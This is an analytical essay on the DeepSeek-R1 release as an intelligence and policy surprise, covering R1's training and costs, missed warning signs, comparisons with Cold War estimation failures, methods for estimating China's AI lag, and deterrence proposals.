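On Tuesday the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek and that Trump saw it as a "wake-up call" for American industry. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reports that she also accused the Biden administration of having "sat on its hands", although Biden had repeatedly restricted chip sales to China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, estimated in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI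 race* that America led by three to six months. On Tuesday evening the Pentagon began to block DeepSeek's website, which Pentagon employees had been using for at least two days.

### What R1 did and how DeepSeek trained it

R1 is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out its working at length, trying an approach, checking it and often starting again. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, four months earlier without publishing how it was trained. R1 let people read its working, which users of free chatbots had not seen before. Allen thinks this explains part of the excitement.

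DeepSeek explained the training in its own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The engineers started with V3-Base, the version of V3 that had read a great deal of text but had no training in answering questions. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program scored each one for being correct and for following a set layout. The engineers then compared each answer with the other 15:

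advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training software adjusts the parameters to make answers like the right ones more likely and those like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

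Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its working grew much longer, and late in training it began to write "wait" often as it went back over its steps.

The output of this version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the engineers first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the trial-and-error training. They used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the base model on the combined set. A final round of trial-and-error training made it more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers.

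R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for the December 2024 version of o1. The two models also scored about the same on a test of fixing real software. R1 was behind on graduate-level science (71.5 to 75.7) and far behind on short factual questions (30.1 to 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from China.

Some Americans suspected that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. When Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI for its evidence, the company declined to give details. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not deliberately trained V3-Base on answers from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it collected contained a significant number of them. V3-Base may therefore have absorbed some ability from American models before the reasoning training began. But if DeepSeek described the reasoning training accurately, no other model supplied answers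 during it, so copying is a poor explanation for the rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Newspapers reported that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. The figure comes from the V3 report, in which DeepSeek assumed that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour and multiplied that rate by 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek gave R1's own costs only in a later version of the R1 paper.

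| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Writing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

R1 thus added only about $294,000 to the cost of V3, so people who attached V3's price to R1 were nearly right by accident. Their real mistake was to treat the price of a successful training run as the cost of the whole programme. DeepSeek had warned against this in the V3 report, directly after giving the total. It said that the figure left out earlier research and all the experiments on designs, methods and data. R1's figure likewise omits trials on a smaller model. Neither includes salaries or the price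 of buying chips. (Allen says that V3's figure also leaves out the final training, but DeepSeek's breakdown includes 5,000 hours of it.)

The reported number of chip-hours is believable. The formula used earlier for training compute gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for 2.788 million hours on chips that achieve 35 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) starts instead from the size of the model and its training data, and predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, about a tenth fewer hours than DeepSeek reported. Anyone who had read the V3 report could have done this calculation in December.

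A fair comparison is between one training run and another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did no better despite using 30.84 million hours on faster-connected H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that run would have cost about $62 million, roughly eleven times V3's $5.6 million. That is an impressive saving, but many people compared the cost of V3's single run with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centres, which are built to serve many runs.

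Part of the saving was to be expected. Fist (2025), who testified for the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, at the same hearing as Allen, estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as equally capable American models developed eight months earlier. He concluded that V3 was not far off the trend, since by his estimate the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. This slightly understates the difference, because at that rate costs fall by a factor of 2.5 in eight months and take about 20 months to fall tenfold. Fist's figures therefore put DeepSeek about a year ahead of the trend in efficiency, although its model was eight months behind in ability.

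The cost of the whole programme is much less certain. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. CSET reported that the firm's founder had earlier given a minimum of 20,000 chips, half of them H100s and half H800s. If the larger figure is right, the V3 run used well under 1 per cent of the chip-hours available in a year. The $1.63 billion is not the cost of V3 alone, because the same servers can train many models, answer customers' questions and do work for High-Flyer.

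DeepSeek had a reason to be discreet about its chips. It could have bought H800s legally until October 2023, but the US government never allowed H100s to be sold in China. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s, while DeepSeek says it used H800s. Allen notes that V3's design is suited to the H800's slow connections to other chips. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s, but it may have had other chips too.

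DeepSeek could get H800s because American officials had underestimated how quickly Nvidia could adapt. According to Allen's sources in government, the officials who wrote the export controls of October 2022 thought Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip for China that complied with them. Instead, Nvidia slowed the connections on finished chips by blowing tiny fuses in them. Officials understood by December 2022 that the controls would not work as intended, but did not change them until October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China.

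### The signs beforehand

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists several early signs. Glowing profiles of DeepSeek in Chinese media in 2023 described its ambition to build human-level AI and its large new office. Hangzhou had China's biggest program subsidizing computing power for developers, worth up to $34 million a year. SemiAnalysis had also written about DeepSeek several times.

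These signs look clearer in hindsight. Many Chinese start-ups that never came near the frontier also received friendly profiles and city subsidies, and readers would soon have ignored an analyst who raised the alarm over each one. In 2023 such evidence justified putting DeepSeek on a list of perhaps a few dozen companies to watch.

By late 2024 the evidence was much more specific. DeepSeek had published the formula it would use to train R1, and V2 had shown that its cost-saving designs worked. On 20 November it put a preview of R1 on its chat site and reported scores on two mathematics tests close to those of o1-preview, the version of o1 then available. Later that month the newsletter ChinaTalk called the company a "quiet giant" in a headline and published an interview in which its founder said his problem was the American chip embargo, not money. V3 came a month later, with parameters anyone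 could download and test, and a report that mentioned R1 by name. An attentive reader could have expected a good Chinese reasoning model about two months before R1's release, but could not have known exactly how good the full version would be.

The Cipher Brief interprets the reported use of DeepSeek at the Pentagon as a sign that some national security staff knew early what it could do, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. According to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report, military personnel downloaded some of DeepSeek's code in the autumn of 2024, and security teams did not worry because they had not realised that it was Chinese. The staff may have just wanted a free programming tool. At most, a few people at the Pentagon knew that the product was useful, and nobody whose job was to follow China seems to have heard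 about it from them.

### Who knew and who did not

AI researchers were the best informed. At a Stanford meeting a couple of weeks after the crash, Zegart found that none of the AI faculty there had been surprised, because they had followed DeepSeek for years. In her podcast with Zegart, Economy recalls that people from American AI companies told her much the same. Some of them may have overestimated in hindsight how much they had foreseen. The Cipher Brief reports that many leading American developers were surprised, and Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, writes that the app stunned many researchers. Probably most specialists knew that DeepSeek was good, but fewer expected it to match o1 on mathematics so soon.

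Investors had the cost figure for a month before they reacted to it. They sold Nvidia shares when the app became popular, reasoning that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer. They overlooked that R1 writes thousands of words of reasoning before each answer, so it needs more computing power to serve its users than a model that answers directly. Nvidia said at the time that running such models would take large numbers of its chips. The argument is sound, although Nvidia had a commercial interest in making it.

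Policymakers were mostly unprepared. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the new administration seemed as surprised as the investors. Thierer (2025), a technology policy analyst, admitted at the April hearing that he was "stunned" too. Six weeks before R1, President Biden's AI adviser had partly explained why, in a conversation published as *International AI Policy* (Buchanan and Allen, 2024). The adviser said that the government understood nuclear weapons, radar and the early internet well because the Pentagon had paid for their development. Private companies pay for frontier AI, he said, so many in government understand it less.

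In Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" By then R1's parameters had been public for nine days, and a few engineers could have tested the model on rented chips and given him a fair answer. Fist also complained to Congress in April that Washington had had only DeepSeek's account of its own models to rely on.

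What the intelligence agencies knew about R1 is still secret. Zegart says that it surprised the CIA, but she does not give a source. The Cipher Brief acknowledges that the agencies' record is classified and infers from the surprise of senior policymakers that they had received no real warning. That inference is weak because officials who have been warned can still be surprised, for example if they thought the event improbable or were busy with more immediate threats, as Langan Riekhof and Lin point out in their general account of surprise. Outsiders can judge the American estimates of the Soviet bomb fairly because the government eventually released them with their dates and dissents, but they cannot yet do the same for R1. If an estimate from November 2024 turned out to have named DeepSeek, the blame would shift from the agencies to the officials who read it.

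### Whether it was a strategic surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin call R1 a "strategic shock" to American policymakers because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce advanced, competitive AI at scale. Their definition of a strategic surprise also requires a change in a strategic field and a major response.

R1 clearly surprised Washington, and it made the common estimate of an American lead of about 18 months hard to defend. But it did not refute the assumption behind the export controls, that a shortage of chips would slow China down. DeepSeek's founder had complained about this shortage, and his engineers had worked around it partly with chips they could buy before Washington tightened the controls. It was also premature to say that China could do this "at scale", since one good model is not evidence that it could build or serve many.

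Some critics reply that R1 was not good enough to count as a strategic surprise. Fist puts DeepSeek's best work about eight months behind the American frontier, and Allen considers its January models equal to the best American ones of the previous summer. Fist's figure, however, compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and counts from the date when Sonnet reportedly finished training. R1 came out four months after the first release of o1 and about five weeks after the version DeepSeek compared it with. In mathematical reasoning, DeepSeek was therefore less than eight months behind, at least relative to released American models.

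R1's lag behind American models would not settle whether it was strategic, because Langan Riekhof and Lin allow that a rival's new capability can be strategic even if the United States had it first. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the delay did not reassure Truman.

Whether R1 changed a strategic field is harder to judge. Allen thought the coverage was out of proportion to the technical achievement. In Froman's collection of comments, the China specialist Rush Doshi divided the commentators into "downplayers", who suspected a hidden supply of chips, and "hypers", who thought DeepSeek had shown that export controls were a mistake. Both groups were arguing about who could build the best model, but Zegart thought R1 mattered more for who would supply models to the rest of the world. By April 2025 people had downloaded DeepSeek's models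 over 12 million times, half as often as Meta's. Chinese open-weight models have since become very popular abroad, so the effect on supply was real, but it built up over many months. Langan Riekhof and Lin class R1 as unexpected behaviour by a rival, but it fits better in their separate category for technologies that spread unexpectedly fast.

The response was modest at first. Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, on 21 January, before the alarm over R1 began, so it was not a response to the model. In April the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a "profound threat" (SiliconANGLE, *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report*, 2025). The Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip exports the same month (Mintz, *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek*, 2025). R1 may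 have encouraged that decision, but Washington had already tightened the limits more than once before DeepSeek drew Congress's attention.

Zegart's term "near miss" fits these facts best. She worries that China will one day gain a technological lead that the United States cannot close, and R1 did not give China that lead. It did show that the US government could overlook a rival's progress even when the rival was publishing it. Calling R1 a strategic shock is defensible if the definition covers a blow to officials' confidence, but the definition also requires a major response, and the evidence from 2025 shows either no such response or one only partly due to R1.

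### Comparison with the bomb and the missile gap

| | Soviet bomb, 1949 | Missile gap, 1957–61 | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of error | Expected too late | Force expected too large | Expected too late, judging by officials' reactions |
| Concealment | Almost complete | High, with boasts about numbers | Low for models and methods; high for chips and training data |
| Mistaken assumption | Poor ore and weak industry would cause long delays | The Soviet Union was steadily deploying its first ICBM | China was far behind, and chip controls would keep it there |
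| Neglected evidence | Calcium shipments; new purity limits for calcium | Few flight tests; no sign of the necessary construction | DeepSeek's papers; the preview of R1; V3; private analysts' reports |
| What corrected the error | Radioactive dust on aircraft filters | Satellite photographs and tests of newer missiles | The release of the model and its app |

The R1 column is the least reliable. The other two rest on dated estimates with numbers in them, while the evidence about R1 consists mostly of what people said after it had startled them. (The error of 1949 is itself easy to exaggerate. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the Soviet test came at least five years before the estimates expected it, but the memorandum they cite gives mid-1953, which is less than four.)

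In 1949 and 1957, American analysts lacked facts that the Soviet government kept secret. A single agent could have corrected the forecast of the Soviet bomb by reporting that the Soviet research reactor had started in December 1946, and analysts needed satellites to establish how many missiles the Soviets had. No single secret would have helped as much with R1. A source inside DeepSeek might have revealed how many chips the company owned, how the unfinished R1 was scoring and when it would be released. Those facts would have been useful, but an analyst needed only the V3 report, the preview of R1 and a few days of testing to learn the main point, that a Chinese laboratory was close behind OpenAI and spending little on each training run.

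R1 was therefore an intelligence problem mainly in the sense that agencies are supposed to read what is public and pass it on. People at Stanford, in American companies and at newsletters had the useful information but, as before Pearl Harbor, did not compare what they knew. According to The Cipher Brief, one reason the information may not have spread is that American intelligence officers must go through a demanding approval process before talking to people in American industry, because the agencies treat such conversations as a form of foreign intelligence collection.

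With better reading, an analyst could have warned in early January that a strong and cheap Chinese reasoning model was coming, but could hardly have predicted that it would cause a rush to download the app and a record fall in Nvidia's shares. Those events depended on the reactions of millions of people, which even DeepSeek could not have known in advance.

The secrecy of American companies also contributed to the surprise. Allen says some of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements were new, but American companies already knew about others and had kept them secret. The public took all of them for Chinese inventions.

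### The Sputnik comparison

Stevens (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, reminded the April hearing that many people had called R1 a "Sputnik moment". The comparison describes the mood well, because in both cases a public demonstration that anyone could follow showed Americans that a country they had thought was well behind was not. Chinese newspapers reported R1 with pride, much as Soviet newspapers had reported the satellite.

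Fist gives three reasons why the comparison with Sputnik misleads. The Soviet Union was the first country to launch a satellite, in 1957, whereas DeepSeek was catching up. Anyone could download R1, while Soviet engineers kept their rocket secret. Those engineers also used Soviet technology, but DeepSeek depended on Nvidia's chips and on the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, which came from Google. Washington could therefore try to restrict DeepSeek's supplies, an option it did not have with Sputnik.

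Sputnik is more useful as a warning about the estimates that follow a shock. It was good evidence that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not of how many it would build. Two months later, American agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles within a few years. In mid-1961 it had four. Similarly, R1 was good evidence that one Chinese laboratory could train an excellent reasoning model on a small number of chips. A single model has almost no bearing on a whole country's chip supply, yet some people concluded from R1 that China no longer needed American chips.

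## Combining the evidence and warning those who decide

An official deciding on a chip ban needs a single judgement of how far China's AI has progressed, but the evidence comes in different forms. Chip counts are in H100-equivalents, model test results are in points or months, and an informant may offer only a rumour. The analyst has to combine this evidence into one judgement and tell the official how much to trust it.

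### The form of a written estimate

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for American agencies. Kent never got the agencies of his day to adopt a fixed scale of probability, but ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) contains one:

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
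| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. They must also state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. ODNI expects them to consider other explanations, report significant disagreements between agencies, name the evidence that would change their minds, and say how the judgement differs from the last one.

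Analysts are less strict in practice. An experienced analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had worked on used this framework, and complains that it requires impossible precision. That is a little unfair, since most of the bands are at least ten points wide. But this width means that "likely" covers both 56 and 79 per cent, so an analyst who has a number in mind should give it as well.

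The analyst first has to specify what is being estimated. The claim "China is close behind" cannot turn out wrong, because it does not specify which models are being compared, on which tests, or what counts as close.

### An illustrative estimate for the end of 2026

The example below estimates how many months China's best model is behind the best American one in general ability. No agency has issued this estimate, and some of its inputs are guesses.

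For released models, the analyst can start from a lag of six to eight months, the range the best tests supported in the first half of 2026. Later results are mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on one index in October, but Anthropic then pulled further ahead. A central estimate of 7.5 months, plus or minus 2.5, seems reasonable.

To estimate the lag between unreleased models, an analyst must correct for the delay before release. If released Chinese models trail American ones by 7.5 months (give or take 2.5), and the delay is four months (give or take two) for American laboratories and two months (give or take one) for Chinese ones, the lag between unreleased models is 7.5 + 4 − 2, or 9.5 months. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(2.5² + 2² + 1²), or about 3.4 months.

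Chips provide a rough check. The five largest American owners have about five times as much computing power as China uses. Suppose that the biggest training runs differ by the same factor, that both sides' methods are equally good, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. China is then 12 × log₁₀ 5, or 8.4 months, behind. But an estimate of effective compute could easily be wrong by a factor of five, which is another 8.4 months in either direction. To combine the two results, the analyst weights each by one over the square of its error:

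(9.5/3.4² + 8.4/8.4²) / (1/3.4² + 1/8.4²) ≈ 9.3 months, with an error of about 3.

The chip count has barely changed the estimate, because tests measure the models China has already trained. It would matter more in a forecast for 2028, because chips limit what China can train next.

| | Released models | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 5 to 10 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Probability that the range is right | 75% (likely) | 60% (likely) |
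| Confidence | Moderate: good tests, but few of the newest models | Low: laboratories rarely disclose when they finished a model |
| Main assumption | The tests cover the abilities that matter | American laboratories hold models back two months longer than Chinese ones |
| If it is wrong | The lag could be half as long in mathematics and twice as long in hacking | With equal delays, the central figure falls to about 7.5 months |
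| Dissent | Agency A says 2 to 5 months, because it gives more weight to programming and mathematics | Agency B says 3 to 10 months, because it thinks China now keeps its best models private |
| What would change the estimate | A CAISI test of K3.1 Pro or its successor that falls outside the range | Dated internal test scores, or a Chinese release that gains many months at once |

The probability for unreleased models is lower because the delays are guesses, and the formula for combining errors cannot correct for that.

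Suppose that a Chinese engineer tells an American officer that his laboratory has finished a model less than six months behind the American frontier. By the table, there is a 40 per cent chance that the true lag lies outside its range. If the analyst splits that evenly between shorter and longer lags, he puts a lag of under six months at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. He thinks he would hear such a story half the time if it were true and a quarter of the time if it were false, since engineers boast and some want asylum. The story is twice as likely if true, so the odds double to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. That justifies looking for confirmation but doesn't overturn the estimate. If a colleague repeats what he heard from the same engineer, that is not further evidence.

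### How often such estimates err

Nobody has published a systematic record of how accurate AI estimates have been. The nearest thing is research on American predictions of foreign nuclear programmes, and its results conflict.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American intelligence estimates of 16 suspected nuclear weapons programmes between the 1940s and the 1990s. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, American intelligence had overestimated nine of them. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on 16 programmes, found that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. It attributed this mainly to policy, because analysts tended to find what the government's existing position implied. Montgomery developed the work into an article with Adam Mount, *Misestimation*, which the Wilson Center's *Alexander H. Montgomery* lists for publication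 in 2014.

Alex Bollfrass came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared American, British and German intelligence in government archives and reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

Much of the conflict probably comes from how Montgomery and Bollfrass counted. Montgomery gave each country a verdict and looked only at suspected proliferators, which leaves out the countries that analysts correctly dismissed. Bollfrass's percentage makes more sense if it covers many separate judgements, most of them easy. Some verdicts also change with time. In 2010 Montgomery doubted American warnings that North Korea was enriching uranium, but in November of that year North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

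Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined the narrower question of whether a country intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80 per cent of nearly 200 testable American judgements made between 1957 and 1966 were right, and accuracy improved sharply over the period. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, analysts were right 39 per cent of the time in 1957, 56 per cent in 1958 and 92 per cent in 1960. Judgements they treated as certain were right 6 times out of 14 in 1957 and 1958, and 29 times out of 31 in the 1960s. Most of the early errors were false alarms about countries such as Sweden, Italy and Japan. Miller concludes that the analysts had learned from their failures. New satellites do not explain the improvement, because they were mainly photographing other countries' programmes.

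Officials' untrained instincts are much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries. Statements they thought 90 per cent likely were true less than 60 per cent of the time, and those they thought 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly. These were quick survey answers, so they are better evidence about the officials who read estimates than about the teams that write them. When analysts in Canada's intelligence secretariat made 1,514 forecasts as part of their work, they were underconfident.

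The officials were also especially prone to believe false statements. An analyst can guard against this by asking the question both ways. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance that China has caught up may also give a 60 per cent chance that it is more than six months behind, even though the two chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent.

None of these percentages carries over directly to AI. Most of the nuclear judgements answered yes-or-no questions, and a test explosion or an inspection eventually settled many of them. China clearly has an AI programme, so analysts have to estimate how many months behind it is. An error of six months would hardly have mattered for most nuclear programmes, but in AI it can be as large as the lag.

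Bollfrass found that analysts did worse on large and complex programmes, and that collecting more information did not seem to make up for it. They also did worse on programmes that relied heavily on imports, although one would expect trade to leave evidence. China's AI effort is enormous, and much of its computing power is imported, smuggled or rented abroad, so an estimator should expect to do worse than the 90 per cent average suggests. International inspections tended to improve the estimates, but Chinese AI is not subject to any equivalent.

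Analysts can quickly find out when they are wrong about AI, which is a great advantage. Miller's analysts improved within about three years. A Chinese laboratory releases an important model every few months, and agencies could check their forecasts against each release if they wrote down in advance what they expected it to score. This would work only for released models, so agencies could become very good at estimating what is in the left-hand column of the table while learning little about the right-hand column.

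The direction of past error in AI is harder to establish. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that American experts once put the US lead at three years or more, and officials were still talking of 18 months when R1 appeared. Those estimates look like underestimates of China. But Chow reported on 22 July 2026 that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks, and the next day CAISI and its British counterpart published hacking tests in which Kimi K3 was far behind. A few episodes like these do not justify a standard correction in either direction.

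### The cost of each error

If a government underestimates a rival, it may fail to protect its power grid or its secrets in time. CIA's *Watching the Bear* recalls that Cold War analysts leaned towards the most plausible worst case, because an underestimate could mean defeat while an overestimate would, they believed, only mean too much insurance.

A simple calculation shows how an official should treat such an imbalance. Let U be the cost of being unprepared for a threat that is real, and O the cost of preparing for one that is not. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the threat is greater than

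O / (O + U).

If U, the harm from an underestimate, is four times O, the harm from an overestimate, the official should prepare whenever the probability exceeds 20 per cent. That threshold already allows for the greater harm of an underestimate, so the analyst should report the probability without adding a margin for caution. If the analyst thinks it is 10 per cent but writes 25 to be safe, caution is counted twice and the official will prepare when he should not.

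O is also larger than it looks, because the rival reacts to preparation. The CIA account criticises Cold War analysts for treating Soviet plans as fixed when they were partly a response to American plans. If needless preparation prompts the rival to arm and this triples O, the threshold in the example rises from 20 to 43 per cent.

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early American programme. Refugee physicists warned of one in 1939, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war. Late in 1944 an American team following the army into Strasbourg found papers showing how little progress the Germans had made. But the Manhattan Project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving it because the German threat had gone.

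The overestimate was still reasonable when Americans made it. They knew very little, and it would have been so disastrous for Hitler to have the only atomic bomb that even a small chance of it justified a large effort. But the case also shows that O can include a programme that continues after the reason for it has gone. By the time analysts had the right answer, the United States had built factories and made plans, and the Soviet Union was spying on them.

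Japan's Fifth Generation project is the best precedent in AI. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by logic and, its planners hoped, understand speech and translate languages. The next year the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a widely read book that Japan might take over the industry. American companies set up a joint research firm in Texas, and Congress relaxed antitrust law so that competitors could do research together. The Pentagon started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. The Japanese project had produced working parallel machines by the time it ended in the early 1990s. They had hardly any commercial effect, because ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper.

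Japan's planners were not trying to deceive anyone when they published ambitious goals, but many Americans read the goals as a forecast. The Pentagon's programme in response missed its own grand aims, though it paid for useful work on parallel computing. Japan was an ally, so the error mostly cost money. The same mistake about China would be more dangerous, because laboratories that believe they are about to lose may cut back on safety testing, and armies may deploy systems they do not yet trust.

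### Who gains from high and low estimates

Almost everyone who comments on Chinese AI has something at stake. The table lists motives inferred from each party's position and does not show that any of them distorts the evidence.

| | Why they might want China to look close | Why they might want China to look far behind |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratories | To argue for government help and lighter rules | To reassure investors and customers |
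| Chip sellers | To argue that export controls have failed and only help Huawei | To argue that selling to China is safe |
| Supporters of export controls | To argue for tighter controls | To show that the controls work |
| Opponents of export controls | To show that the controls have failed | To argue that nobody needs them |
| American agencies | To win funds and avoid blame for a missed warning | To make current policy look successful |
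| Beijing | To gain prestige and investment | To avoid provoking new restrictions |

Every row has two entries, so knowing who is speaking does not tell an analyst which way to correct. The same Commerce Secretary who runs the export controls said that American AI dominates. The *South China Morning Post*, which published Chow's report of a lead of only weeks, belongs to Alibaba, whose new model was one of the two behind that claim. (The article disclosed this.)

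Analysts can test a statement by asking what the speaker would have said if the opposite were true. If a chip seller would call Huawei a formidable competitor whether or not it was one, the claim is not evidence and should not change an analyst's estimate. If the same company told its investors that Huawei had taken none of its customers, an analyst should pay attention, because the company would be giving up its best argument against export controls.

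Montgomery's main recommendation is to separate intelligence work from policy. To do this, an agency can choose its tests before it sees the results, as CAISI did with V4, and set the range of its estimate before it learns which decision depends on it. It can also publish its past estimates with scores for accuracy. ODNI's rules forbid analysts from shaping a judgement to suit a particular policy and provide an ombudsman they can complain to. But an analyst who saw the Director dismiss the heads of the National Intelligence Council in May 2025 might hesitate to report an unwelcome estimate, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

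### What governments have done since 2025

In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Those studies alone would have been a poor guide to China's progress, but CAISI's task is broader. According to NIST, its parent agency, CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, reports that the plan also has the Energy Department, CAISI and the National Security Council assess what foreign frontier projects mean for national security. A year later the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* found that model evaluation had progressed further than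 the plan's proposed market in computing power.

The intelligence agencies' public work is much vaguer. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that their annual threat assessment of March 2026 gave AI far more prominence than the previous two did. In its section on AI, ODNI (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" and reports that China aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. It does not estimate how far behind China is, even as a range, or the probability that China will succeed. The same document does give numerical estimates for other threats. It estimates that al-Qa'ida has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, and that the number of missiles able to strike the United States will grow from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035.

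The classified version may contain figures for AI. The public version could too, since CAISI already publishes its estimate of China's lag in months. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies underestimate America's adversaries, particularly in cyberspace and over Taiwan. Readers can't tell from the public text whether the agencies also underestimate Chinese AI, because it gives no figure that could be too low.

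After R1, The Cipher Brief proposed enlarging ODNI's small office for economic security and emerging technology into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The center would combine all kinds of sources, plan collection and deal with companies on the agencies' behalf. The National Intelligence Council would write regular net assessments of important technologies and brief Congress and the public every year. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that if Washington ever took over the development of human-level AI, the project should have its own division to track adversaries' progress and plan for events such as the theft of a model.

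A centre would address the failure over R1 fairly directly, because the useful facts were public and nobody had the job of collecting them and telling officials. It would have helped less with estimating when the Soviets would have a bomb, since every agency consulted in 1948 accepted the same wrong date. A single centre could also make such shared errors more likely by silencing dissent. In 1960 the Army and Navy were closest to the truth about Soviet missiles, and a central office might well have overruled them.

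The sensible compromise is to centralise measurement and leave judgement to several agencies. One technical team would count chips, test models and publish its methods. Each agency would then draw its own conclusions from the team's data, as in an NIE. CAISI already tests models and is the government's main contact with AI companies, so it might be able to supply the American half of a net assessment, including unreleased models. But it belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so a minister could try to influence its results. Regular joint tests with the British institute, like those of Kimi K3, would make that harder.

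Reorganisation cannot make officials read what they receive. A warning works best when it is tied to a decision. An official can easily ignore "China is likely to be 5 to 10 months behind", but may act on "if the next Chinese model passes this hacking test, power companies will have about six months to fix their systems".

### Deterrence and what each state can see

Some plans for avoiding a dangerous race depend on good estimates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, could dominate all others. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, beginning with spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then moving to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try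 to gain sole control. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

The threat works only if each state can see the other's progress. The state making the threat has to know which project to attack and when, and has to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre used to answer customers' questions. The other state has to believe that its rival would notice. This was easier with nuclear weapons, because a missile launch is unmistakable and early-warning systems can detect it. MAIM requires a state to act on something that its rival is about to achieve inside a computer.

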